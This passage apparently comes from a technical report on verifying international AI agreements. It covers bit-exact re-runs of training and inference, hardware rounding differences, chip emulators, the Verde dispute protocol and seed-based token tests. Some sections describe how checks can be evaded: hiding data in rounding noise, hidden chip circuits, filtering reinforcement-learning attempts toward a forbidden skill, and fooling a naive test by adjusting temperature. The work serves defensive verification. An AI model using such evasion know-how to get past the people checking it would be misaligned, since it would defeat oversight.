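The server also needs enough memory and speed. The checkpoint and gradient together take 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each and leave no room for intermediate results. A smaller server could keep most of this data in ordinary memory and load one layer at a time, but it would run more slowly.

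As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion of its parameters for each token, one step would take an H100 about 20 hours at 40% of its maximum speed. Three racks of 72 H100s each would take five to six minutes per step, or about nine hours for a segment of 100 steps.

### What makes training harder to repeat than inference

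The backward pass often uses atomic addition, which adds numbers in a random order. In attention, many processors contribute to the gradient for the same token. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same backward pass ten times with ordinary kernels and found that the largest difference in the gradient averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on the type of attention. There was no difference with kernels that added in a fixed order.

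They consider the rest of a language model easier because, as in inference, a chip can usually keep its processors busy without splitting any one sum between them.

The chips also have to add up their gradients, because in data parallelism each chip or group of chips processes a different part of the batch. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, sets the order of addition based on the number of chips and how they are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same numbers on a single device, the total differed from NCCL's by about one part in 100 billion.

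Even a difference that small matters because each update carries it into all later steps. *AutoParallel* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model twice on 32 GPUs, with the same starting weights and data but the work divided differently. Over the last 100 of 1,000 steps, the two runs' prediction errors differed by 0.82% on average, even though both runs honestly followed the same recipe. Short segments limit this drift because each re-run starts from the recorded state.

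Some training methods add randomness deliberately. DeepSeek rounds certain gradients up or down at random before sending them between chips, which halves the amount of data sent. A server can repeat this only if it can generate the same random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues use a generator that calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how many processors share the work.

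### Can a small server add like a large cluster?

A server with fewer devices than the training cluster can re-run a training step if the cluster adds numbers in a fixed order that the server can follow. Donaghy and colleagues designed their software for this. They trained their model on six machines with eight H100s each, and their audit program can repeat any step on a single device.

Within each machine, the cluster adds the eight chips' gradients in numerical order. It then combines the machines' totals in pairs. With four machines, the calculation is:

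(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + (*g*₃ + *g*₄)

The audit program does each chip's computation in turn. It computes *g*₁ and *g*₂ and adds them, does the same for *g*₃ and *g*₄, and then adds the two sums. It rounds at the same points as the original run, so the result is identical. At the measured speed per chip, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a step that took the cluster 28 seconds, and more than two years to repeat the whole run.

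Adding gradients in pairs also saves memory. With 1,024 machines, the server would never need to keep more than 11 partial gradients at once. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 44 terabytes instead of about 4,100. The server needs only two partial gradients in working memory at a time and can keep the others on disk, although disks make a server much slower to wipe.

To repeat the work in sequence, the server needs a more detailed record than for inference:

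| What to record | Why the server needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, how they were grouped and the order in which they added | To combine the gradients in the same order |
| How each chip divided its share of the batch | Each chip adds up several smaller gradients first |
| Position in the training data and the seeds for all random choices | To use the same text and the same random numbers |
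| Kernel versions, number formats and optimiser settings | To round in the same places |
| Skipped steps and returns to earlier checkpoints | To follow the path the run actually took |
| Values carried over from earlier steps | A checkpoint of the current weights may not be enough |

The last two rows matter in practice. Donaghy and colleagues' software skipped ten updates after two unusually large gradients. When the prediction error jumped, DeepSeek's software returned to a slightly earlier step, then for a while used weights from earlier steps to choose experts. A server that started in the middle of such a period would need those expert choices or the older weights.

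Even how a chip averages gradients can change the result. Some chips divide by the number of gradients, while others multiply by its reciprocal, which can round differently. Donaghy and colleagues always multiply by the reciprocal.

Their test did not cover every way of dividing up a model. Tensor parallelism requires sums across chips inside every layer, not just at the end of the step. NVIDIA's fast method of adding within a machine is not repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes, and the repeatable settings reduce communication speed by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call tensor parallelism the hard case and propose writing a kernel that adds in a fixed order. A small server could imitate such a kernel by computing each chip's part in turn, but it would have to do so in every layer.

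### What repeatable training costs

The published measurements range from almost nothing to a fivefold slowdown, largely because they concern different kinds of repeatability.

| Source | What it measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% |
| Qiang and colleagues | Backward pass of attention only, with an existing repeatable kernel | Up to 37.9% less output |
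| *DeepSeek-V4* | Its full set of repeatable kernels | "Minimal", with no figure |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training on 48 H100s with results that other kinds of chip can reproduce | 5.2 times as long |

The attention figure overstates the slowdown of a full training step, because attention is only part of the step. Better scheduling also recovers some of the lost speed. Qiang and colleagues, some at ByteDance, used it to speed up the repeatable backward pass by up to 28%, which made a whole model block about 5% faster. They say this matches ByteDance's experience on thousands of GPUs. With the newer kernels in *FoldAttention* (2026), the time for a training step of a 1-billion-parameter model was within 0.5% of the time with ordinary kernels, and three runs of 2,000 steps produced identical weights.

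DeepSeek, whose largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, provides the best evidence that the method works for very large models. It gave each processor its own space for partial gradients, added the gradients in a fixed order, and made similar changes to the parts that send tokens to experts. According to a participant in the debate over the AI Futures Project's plan, Thinking Machines Lab also trains its own models with repeatable software and reports a 5% slowdown.

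Donaghy and colleagues' software is slower because it must produce bit-identical results on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, so it cannot use each chip's fastest order of addition. Hashing the full state added another six seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six machines. They expect to remove most of that by hashing on the GPUs. If an agreement gave the server the same hardware model as the prover, results would not need to match across different chips. None of these tests combined a slowdown of a few percent with a re-run on a much smaller machine.

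### The objection to freezing the software

A developer could object that exact re-runs would force it to rebuild all its training software, because some operations have no fast repeatable version, and then freeze it, because any update might change the rounding. Cankaya's inference tests support the concern about updates, since a major update to NVIDIA's software changed the results.

The work can also be difficult. DeepSeek had to find separate solutions for attention, experts and one unusually small matrix multiplication. Donaghy and colleagues found that their 8-bit attention kernel was returning gradients of zero for part of the model, and they had to write a correction that gave the same bits on every type of hardware. A developer would have to repeat some of this work each time it changed its model's design.

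Updates are the weaker part of the objection. Since every segment starts from a saved state, the developer can change its software between segments as long as it records the change and keeps a working copy of the old version. If a repair is urgent, the developer can end the current segment early. The server can handle old versions as it does for inference, which is inconvenient but much less restrictive than freezing the software.

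The lack of repeatable operations is a more serious problem, especially for tensor parallelism, but developers have their own reasons to solve it. DeepSeek uses repeatable training to find faulty hardware and trace the causes of sudden errors, and Qiang and colleagues say repeatable training is becoming standard practice in industry. The overhead also seems acceptable if Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' measurements hold for larger models.

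The evidence therefore favours requiring exact re-runs for ordinary pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. The parties could allow a short list of exceptions for operations that nobody has yet made repeatable, with an end date for each. The prover could record the result of each exempted operation. The server would check that this result was within the expected rounding error, then use it to repeat everything else exactly. This would suit small results better than a full gradient, which takes 4 terabytes per step for a trillion-parameter model.

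### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The updated model then produces the next attempts, so the prover cannot commit to the training data in advance because it doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues note that this also rules out a random data order, one of their main defences against forged records.

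The server can check each part separately:

- **Writing:** It repeats a sample of the attempts with the weights that produced them, using the methods for inference.
- **Scoring:** It runs the scoring program again on the recorded attempts.
- **Updating:** It repeats the training step with the recorded attempts and scores.

This saves a lot of computing because the server can check an update without generating every attempt again. But all three checks could pass even if the prover had generated many more attempts and kept only those that steered the model towards a forbidden skill. The prover should therefore commit to every attempt before scoring it, including those it later discards.

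DeepSeek already keeps much of the necessary record. It saves each token as the model writes it, so an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped. Starting again would favour short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. When the model uses a computer to complete a task, DeepSeek logs every command and its result. A server could feed these results back to the model without running the commands. To test whether the log is accurate, the server would have to run some of the commands again, which may be impossible if they involved a website that has since changed.

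In reinforcement learning, the software that generates the attempts is often different from the software that trains on them, and the two can give different probabilities for the same token. Those probabilities affect the training update, so the prover has to record which ones it used. Xin and colleagues list four systems that make the two sets of probabilities identical, including one from Thinking Machines Lab. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the lab worked with a project called slime to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

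Some training also depends on other models. In the final stage of its training, DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten specialised models by comparing its probabilities with theirs. To re-run one of those steps, the server would need the weights of every specialised model that contributed to it, or committed copies of their outputs.

Repeating only the updates is much faster. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) describes a test that saved compressed gradients from 60 updates to a small part of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and replayed them in 26 seconds. Such a replay can confirm that the optimiser turned those gradients into the final weights, but the server must still repeat the backward pass to check whether the gradients came from the declared text.

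## Standardising hardware so that results can be compared

A server that follows the recorded order of addition can still get a different result, because part of that order is built into the chip. Cankaya ran the same prompt through a 7-billion-parameter model on seven NVIDIA products. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 gave identical results, but the A100, the A40 and the L40S each gave different results.

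An agreement therefore needs rules about hardware as well as software. The parties have five main options, listed here from strictest to loosest.

| What the parties standardise | Why results match | Main cost | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hardware model in the server and the data centre | The built-in arithmetic is identical | A different server for each kind of data centre | A flaw that every chip of that model shares |
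| A register of approved hardware models, with spares | The server uses a spare of the declared model | Buying and storing chips | Unregistered chips and worn-out spares |
| A fixed software library | The same programs group the additions in the same way | Delayed updates and some lost speed | Chips with different built-in arithmetic |
| A prescribed order of arithmetic | Every chip rounds at the same points | Much slower computing for the prover | Chips that cannot follow the prescribed steps |
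| A published description of each chip's rounding | Software on another processor can imitate the chip | Slow re-runs, and expert work on each new chip | A detail missing from the description |

The cost falls on different parties. A prescribed order slows all the prover's work, while imitation slows only the sample that the server re-runs.

### Why chips round differently

AI chips do most of a model's arithmetic in matrix units, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, point out that no public document specifies exactly how these circuits calculate. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, used experiments to work this out for NVIDIA's chips.

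An NVIDIA matrix unit lines up several products by size, cuts off the digits that don't fit, and adds what remains. For the common 16-bit formats, the details depend on the generation:

| Chip | Products added at once | Binary digits kept after the point |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 |

Suppose a matrix unit adds 1 and four products that each equal 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. The exact total is 1 + 2⁻²³. An A100 keeps only 24 binary digits after the point, so it drops all four products and returns 1. An H100 keeps 25 digits and returns the exact total.

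AMD's chips differ from NVIDIA's and from one another in how they do arithmetic. The MI100 adds four products exactly in one 16-bit format and rounds only the total, while its successor treats extremely small numbers as zero. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani conclude in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) that software settings cannot make different matrix units give the same results.

Chips with matching matrix units can still produce different results. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the L40S and the A100 do 16-bit arithmetic identically, but the two chips gave different results in Cankaya's test of a whole model, probably because the software chose different kernels for them. The parties therefore have to test complete AI models rather than rely on comparing circuits.

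### Using the same chips

The simplest rule is that the server must use the same hardware model as the original computation. Then nobody has to know how the chip rounds numbers, and the re-run can use fast commercial software. The prover still has to record the software versions, batch sizes and other conditions described above.

Matching the verification server's chips to the data centre's is inexpensive when the data centre uses one kind of chip, because the server re-runs only a sample of the workloads. A prover with six kinds of chip would need six kinds of server.

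A register would allow more variety. The parties would list the hardware models that data centres may use for declared work and keep spare units of each. With ten approved models, eight chips of each and a second set in reserve, they would need 160 chips, a small purchase compared with a data centre of 100,000. Inspectors should draw the spares at random from the prover's deliveries, so that nobody can prepare special units for the server.

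The register should group products by test results, not by name. In Cankaya's test, an H200 could have replaced an H100, which would reduce the number of spares needed. An A40 could not have replaced an A100, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. Before treating two products as interchangeable, the parties should run several approved models on both, with different prompt lengths and batch sizes, and reject the pairing if the outputs differ by even one bit.

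Comparable results require the same driver as well as the same chips. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, explain that the driver produces the finished machine code for some programs when they load. A driver update can therefore change the results of a program that nobody has edited. The parties should store approved drivers alongside the spare chips.

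### Fixing the software library

A matrix unit cannot handle a large matrix multiplication all at once, so a software library divides it into pieces. NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS, selects from many kernels using an unpublished rule. If the server and the data centre run the same version of cuBLAS on the same hardware model, it should select the same kernels on both.

Existing guarantees of reproducible results are narrow. According to Yang and colleagues, the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a popular AI programming tool, covers only one release on one platform. Intel's mathematical library gives identical results only if the program, the processor instructions and the number of parallel threads stay the same. Intel warns that fixing the processor instructions can cut speed by more than half.

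A fixed library could also delay developers' use of faster software by months. Yang and colleagues offer a way to relax this rule. They wrote a formal description of everything in a matrix multiplication kernel that affects rounding, such as where it splits a long sum, and left out settings that affect only speed. Two kernels with the same description should give the same bits.

They then reverse-engineered cuBLAS's arithmetic and rebuilt it in Triton, an open-source programming language for GPUs. Their version's outputs matched cuBLAS's bit for bit on NVIDIA's GB300, GB200 and H100, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. An agreement could therefore specify the arithmetic and let developers change the program that performs it.

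Yang and colleagues also built a tool that compares two compiled kernels without running them. It accepts them as equivalent only if it can establish that they always give the same results. If a faster kernel passed this check, a developer could install it without reopening negotiations. The tool sometimes rejects kernels that are equivalent, so a rejected update would need further study.

These measures do not make an A100's results match an H100's, because when a library uses the GPU's matrix unit for additions, that unit also determines the rounding.

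### Prescribing the order of arithmetic

The parties can get matching results from different chips by specifying every step that involves rounding. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an early, less direct method, in which the trainer calculates in a more precise format and then rounds to the ordinary one. Differences between chips usually affect only the extra digits, so rounding removes them. When a number is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the checker rounds it the same way.

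Training a version of GPT-2, an older language model, took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with this method. The 1.5-billion-parameter version also produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step, or 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) objects that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits.

Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, built a library called RepOps (Reproducible Operators) that prevents the differences. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the chip compute many sums at once but adds the products within each sum one at a time, in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, which chips and software libraries approximate differently.

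This takes longer because the chip can do less of the work in parallel. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary software, with both using 32-bit numbers:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 1-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 | 58% |
| Training the same model | A100 | 67% |
| Inference, 1-billion-parameter Llama model | T4, an older and smaller GPU | 218% |
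| Training the same model | T4 | 374% |
| Inference, 8-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 with more memory | 98% |
| Fine-tuning a small part of the same model | A100 with more memory | 126% |

These figures understate what a leading developer would lose, because the 2025 version of RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time. Developers usually run large models in formats of 16 bits or fewer, which matrix units process much faster than 32-bit numbers.

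Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended RepOps to many GPUs for the much slower training run described above. Their work also shows how each additional type of chip limits the arithmetic the others can use. Some chips calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes NVIDIA's chips and ordinary processors do the same. Adding a less capable chip later might mean changing the arithmetic for everyone, so the parties should agree on the list of chips first.

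Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, because adding integers in a different order gives the same total as long as the total fits in the available space. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) lists it as a way to get identical results on different devices. But the prover would have to convert its models and the software that runs them to integer arithmetic, and the need for this conversion is also an obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs.

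A computer can also add floating-point numbers exactly if it keeps enough digits and rounds only at the end. Yang and colleagues describe how to do this for 64-bit numbers with a 2,098-bit running total, but such methods take several times as much computation as ordinary addition.

### How Verde narrows a dispute to one operation

Verde, the system for which Arun and colleagues built RepOps, settles disagreements between two parties who ran the same program. A referee with much less computing power can decide who is right without repeating the whole computation, because parties who started from the same point and finished with different results must have a first point of disagreement.

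Suppose two parties each train a model for 10,000 steps and finish with different weights:

1. Each party sends the referee hashes of the model's state at every 100th step. The hashes match at step 4,200 but not at step 4,300.
2. Both parties repeat those 100 steps and send a hash for each one. The first mismatch is at step 4,257.
3. Both parties repeat that step and list its operations in order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
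4. If the parties describe different operations, the referee checks the agreed program. If their inputs differ, it traces the inputs back to an earlier hash on which both parties agreed. If only their outputs differ, it obtains the inputs and repeats that one operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. Even the largest operation in most language models can be broken into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

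The parties can save fewer states during training if they accept repeating more of it in a dispute. With 100 saved states, they repeat about 1% of the training. With 20, they repeat just under 6%, but storage for an 8-billion-parameter model falls from a few terabytes to a few hundred gigabytes. Hashing every step from the start would avoid this repetition, but Arun and colleagues found that hashing the training state of a model that size once took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor.

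In Cankaya's server room, the two parties could be the prover's and verifier's clusters, with the third party's controller as referee. A disagreement about a whole training segment would then narrow to one multiplication that experts could examine. The referee would have to be inside the sealed room, because the inputs to that multiplication might include secret weights.

Verde guarantees a correct outcome only if at least one party is honest. If both clusters make the same error, their hashes match and there is no dispute. Honest clusters must also produce identical results, bit for bit, or the referee will treat the first harmless rounding difference as evidence of cheating. Verde therefore depends on RepOps or another method of ensuring this.

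### Working out a chip's rounding from outside

A published description of each chip would let the prover keep its fast hardware and software, because the server would do the extra work of imitating them. Manufacturers have not published such descriptions, so researchers have had to produce their own.

Xie and colleagues find the order in which a matrix unit adds numbers by giving it a huge number, its negative, and several small numbers of equal size. If the chip adds a small number before the two huge ones cancel, the small number is lost to rounding. Those added afterwards remain, so the total shows how many came after the cancellation. Repeating the test with the huge numbers in different positions reveals the whole order.

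Xie and colleagues' simulator, MMA-Sim, covers the matrix units of eight NVIDIA and two AMD chip architectures. They compared it with the real chip on more than a million sets of random inputs for each instruction, and every bit matched. Khattak and Mikaitis also test on millions of random inputs, and correct their simulators until no mismatches remain.

Random tests can still miss rare cases, because 16 products of 8-bit numbers have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations of inputs. A user's report of a mismatch led Khattak and Mikaitis to find an unusual rule that the A100 applies to extremely small numbers. They also found that a V100 can treat 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 differently, although both equal 2.25. When the chip adds two more products, each equal to 2⁻²³, the sum includes them in the first case but not in the second.

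Published findings sometimes conflict. An earlier study reported that AMD's MI100 kept three extra digits while adding, but Khattak and colleagues found that it adds exactly. They had no access to CDNA 4, the AMD architecture that followed the ones they tested.

A mistake in a chip's description could make an honest prover fail a check. A dishonest prover could also blame a mismatch on undocumented behaviour of the chip. The parties can test that claim by running the disputed operation on a spare chip, so they should keep a few real chips even if they normally use software.

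### Cankaya's emulator

*Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, with verification as one of its purposes. Reproducing a whole language model is harder because attention and other operations have their own rounding. Cankaya wrote an emulator that also imitates these operations and runs entirely on ordinary processors. It has four main parts:

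- **Matrix units:** The emulator uses the findings of Khattak and Mikaitis and of Xie and colleagues. It lines up the products, cuts off the same digits as the chip, adds the rest as whole numbers and converts the total to the chip's output format.
- **Special functions:** NVIDIA chips approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with built-in tables, which can be off by up to two units in the last binary digit. Cankaya ran every possible input through the real circuits and stored the results. The table for exponentials takes up 4 gigabytes.
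- **Kernels:** The emulator adds the blocks in the same order as the original kernel and rounds to 16 bits at the same points. It also copies cases in which the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding.
- **Kernel selection:** Cankaya asked cuBLAS which kernel it would use for each size of matrix and recorded the answers in a catalogue. This takes minutes and needs doing only once for each hardware model and AI model.

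Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Cankaya compared the emulator's results with those from cuBLAS and CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source alternative to cuBLAS.

| Chip | Part of the model | Compared with CUTLASS | Compared with cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Feed-forward block | No differences | No differences |
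| A100 | Attention block, 4,000 tokens | No differences | Same results for the matrix multiplications before and after attention |
| L40S | Feed-forward block | No differences | No differences |
| L40 | Feed-forward block | No differences | Up to 71% of one operation's numbers differed at 256 tokens, without the catalogue |
| H100 | Feed-forward block | No differences | No differences at 250 tokens or more; 37.9% of one operation's numbers differed at 100 tokens |

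The attention test compared about 71 million numbers. Cankaya also ran the whole model on an A100 with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens and again found no differences.

These results show that a server can check a chip's computations without containing that chip. However, the emulator does not yet support most leading models, because they use a mixture of experts. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no operations that would need a new kind of arithmetic, so extending the emulator looks feasible, but the extension still has to be built and tested.

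The mismatch on the H100 came from a family of closed-source kernels called nvjet, which cuBLAS sometimes uses for short inputs. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of cuBLAS may help resolve this mismatch. Cankaya has not emulated other manufacturers' chips or the backward pass of training, although existing simulators of AMD's matrix units would be a starting point.

Emulation is slow, but a verifier can keep the total work manageable by checking only a modest sample of ordinary requests. Cankaya considers 3,200 challenges of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Three modern server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day. Emulating the chip's rounding would probably multiply the work by at least ten, so the server would need at least 30 to finish in the same time. For 32,000 challenges of 100,000 tokens each, it would need at least 2,750.

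### Identical chips or different ones

A server with the same hardware model as the prover's can easily reproduce the results of honest work, but it also has the same flaws. For example, the manufacturer could hide a circuit in every chip of that model that returns a chosen result when the input contains a certain pattern. The prover's chips and the server's would then return the same false result, so the re-run would match.

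Hiding the expected answer from the accelerator, as in Cankaya's draft, does not prevent this, because the flawed chip produces the same answer by itself.

Chips from different manufacturers are unlikely to contain the same hidden circuit. But they round numbers differently, so re-runs would constantly fail to match the original results, even when no one had cheated. If the parties ignored small differences to avoid this, a cheat could hide information in them.

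Emulation can let the verifier match the prover's results on independent hardware. The verifier can emulate the prover's chip on processors made in its own country, which need not resemble that chip. If the prover's chip contained a hidden circuit, the published description of the chip would probably omit it, because the researchers' test inputs would be unlikely to trigger it. The emulator would then calculate the result without the circuit's interference, and a mismatch with the chip's result would expose the circuit.

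Prescribing the order of arithmetic operations also lets different chips produce the same results, so the server can use different chips from the prover's without emulating them. However, this slows the prover much more, so most developers would probably prefer a slower server.

The best arrangement for now is to re-run every challenge on the prover's hardware model and emulate a random subset of them on independent processors. Emulating 300 of the 3,200 challenges would give a 95% chance of including at least one false record if 1% of the records were false. The two sides should write their emulators separately, because a bug in shared software could defeat both emulators.

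Cankaya also suggests that a verifier could build its own accelerators with the same arithmetic as the prover's chips. These would be fast and independent, but designing and manufacturing them would probably take years. By then, the prover might have moved on to newer chips.

### Keeping up with new chips

Manufacturers now release new AI chips almost every year, and a new chip may need a new description of its arithmetic even if it uses the same number formats as the old one. The B200 handles 16-bit numbers in the same way as the H100, so existing descriptions of that arithmetic still apply. For one type of 8-bit calculation, however, the B200 keeps 25 binary digits after the point instead of the H100's 13.

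Producing a description still takes an expert, who has to study each mismatch and guess which feature of the chip explains it. Khattak and Mikaitis regard full automation as an open problem. To avoid delaying new data centres, the parties could approve a new chip as soon as they have enough spares, and set a deadline for the emulator. Until that deadline, they would have less protection against flaws that all chips of that model share.

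If the verifier can challenge records for five years, the server must be able to reproduce computations that old chips ran five years earlier. Spare chips may fail, and manufacturers may stop making replacements. An emulator doesn't wear out, but the parties should finish it and test it against working chips while they still have some.

#### Chinese and American chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and China makes its own, so the two countries' data centres may use different hardware. A verifier from either country might therefore need the other country's chips to check its data centres. Each government could make a narrow exception for spare chips that stay in a guarded server room. The exception would cover hundreds of chips, too few for a large training run.

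If a government refused to allow even that, the other side would have to rely on emulation. None of the simulators described here covers a Chinese AI chip, so researchers would first have to examine some of these chips. They could do this in a joint laboratory in the country that made the chips and take home only the test results. Each side should be able to choose its own test inputs, since a manufacturer could otherwise prepare a chip to pass a known test.

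#### What manufacturers should disclose

An agreement could ask manufacturers to publish how many products a matrix unit adds at once, how many digits it keeps, how it rounds and how it treats extremely small numbers. They should also provide the tables for special functions and the rule by which their software chooses kernels. Outsiders have already worked out much of this for several generations of chips, so publishing it would reveal less than companies might claim, even if they regard some of it as a trade secret.

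The parties would still have to test whatever the manufacturers published, because a description could contain mistakes or leave something out on purpose. Disclosure would mainly save time, because researchers would know what to look for.

#### Who would maintain the standard

No existing body does this work for an AI agreement. The Open Compute Project has standardised some small number formats, but not the arithmetic that chips perform with them. An IEEE working group, P3109, is developing standards for low-precision numbers. These efforts could make future chips more alike, but someone would still have to test each chip, store the spares and correct the emulators.

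A small technical office run jointly by the parties could keep the register of chips, the approved drivers and the test results. It would have a laboratory in each country so that neither side controlled all the chips. The parties should agree on the admission tests in advance and make approval automatic for any chip that passes. Otherwise, one government could hold back a rival's new data centre by refusing to register its chips.

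## Judging results that match only approximately

Sometimes an exact re-run is impossible. The prover may have lost its log of batch sizes, or its data centre may use a chip for which the parties have neither an emulator nor a spare. The server can still repeat the computation, but some of its numbers will differ from the originals because of rounding. The verifier then has to decide which differences are too large for rounding to explain.

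Researchers give the server the recorded answer and check, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. Letting the server write its own answer and comparing the two texts would not help much, because once one token differs, the model continues from different words and the answers drift apart.

### Replaying with the same seed

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, short for Divergence From Reference, turned this idea into a test in November 2025. They found that when two machines use the same seed, usually more than 98% of the tokens match, even if the machines round differently. The test works as follows:

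1. The prover hands over the prompt, the answer, the seed and the sampling settings, such as the temperature.
2. The server reads the prompt and answer together in one pass and obtains the model's score for every candidate token at every position.
3. It generates the random noise from the seed and adds it to the scores. The candidate with the highest total is the token the server would have chosen.
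4. It subtracts the recorded token's total from that highest total. The difference is zero if the tokens match. A cap keeps a few extreme values from dominating.
5. It averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

In the earlier example of the two birthplaces, the totals were 2.6 for "New York" and 2.3 for "Queens". The difference is 0 if the recorded answer is "New York" and 0.3 if it is "Queens". In honest runs of the model Qwen3-8B, only about one token in 1,000 differed by that much.

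The shared seed makes the test hard to fool. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how surprising the recorded tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by compressing a model to 4 bits and adjusting the temperature until the average surprise looked normal. The seed-based test still detected the compressed model.

### How a threshold trades one error for another

Suppose 1% of tokens mismatch when the prover is honest, and 3% mismatch when it secretly stores the model's KV cache in 8 bits instead of 16. Karvonen and colleagues measured rates close to these for Qwen3-8B. A verifier could count mismatches and fail the prover if there are too many.

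| Tokens checked | Fail the prover at | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 mismatches | 8% | 42% |
| 100 | 5 mismatches | 0.3% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 20 mismatches | 0.3% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 200 mismatches | Under 1 in a million | Under 1 in a million |

When the verifier checks 100 tokens, a stricter threshold catches more violations but accuses more honest provers. Checking more tokens reduces both missed violations and false accusations. In 1,000 tokens, an honest prover averages 10 mismatches and a cheating prover averages 30, a difference large enough that random variation rarely makes one look like the other.

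This calculation assumes that mismatches occur independently, but in practice they cluster. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found an average of 0.83 mismatches per honest answer from a small Llama model. If mismatches were spread evenly at random, about 56% of the answers would contain at least one, but only 41% did. A verifier should therefore draw its tokens from many answers, since 1,000 tokens from one long answer may give less information than the table indicates.

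### What the token test detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Each model generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used NVIDIA A100 and H200 chips, with the model on one chip or split across four. In the other runs, the researchers changed one setting.

The measure of detection is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen altered batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows a stricter version for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model on which detection was hardest of the three. This version uses the same scale but counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

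| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, but AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, including high ones. A verifier that wants few false alarms should plan on about 1,000 tokens.

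The temperature change went undetected because honest runs from different chips varied too much. When the server matched the original run's chip type, software and division of work, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. For the two smaller models, mixing chips made almost no difference.

#### Deciding which runs count as honest

Checking more tokens does not help if honest setups differ from one another as much as a violation would. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM and changed nothing else, the average difference was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the model compressed to 4 bits. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main set of honest results.

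The parties to an agreement would also have to negotiate whether to count the Hugging Face runs as honest. Counting them could let a compressed model pass, but excluding them could fail a prover that used Hugging Face's software honestly. The parties should approve specific setups and jointly measure each one, because a prover that supplied its own "honest" runs could choose noisy ones to raise the threshold.

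As a shortcut, Karvonen and colleagues suggest measuring how much a small deliberate change, such as storing the KV cache in 8 bits, alters the results, and accepting any result that differs by no more than that amount. This would suit a company checking its supplier, but in an agreement it would let every prover make that change without declaring it.

### Comparing compressed activations

Matching tokens reveal little about what happens inside a model, so the token test needs hundreds or thousands of them. Karvonen and colleagues' second test compares activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each token. A single layer often produces 4,096 or more of these numbers per token, too many to store for every answer.

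The prover therefore multiplies them by a table of random numbers to get a fingerprint of perhaps 8 or 32 numbers. The server computes its own fingerprint with the same table and measures the distance between the two. Unlike a hash, this compression roughly preserves distances, so a small rounding difference changes the fingerprint only slightly.

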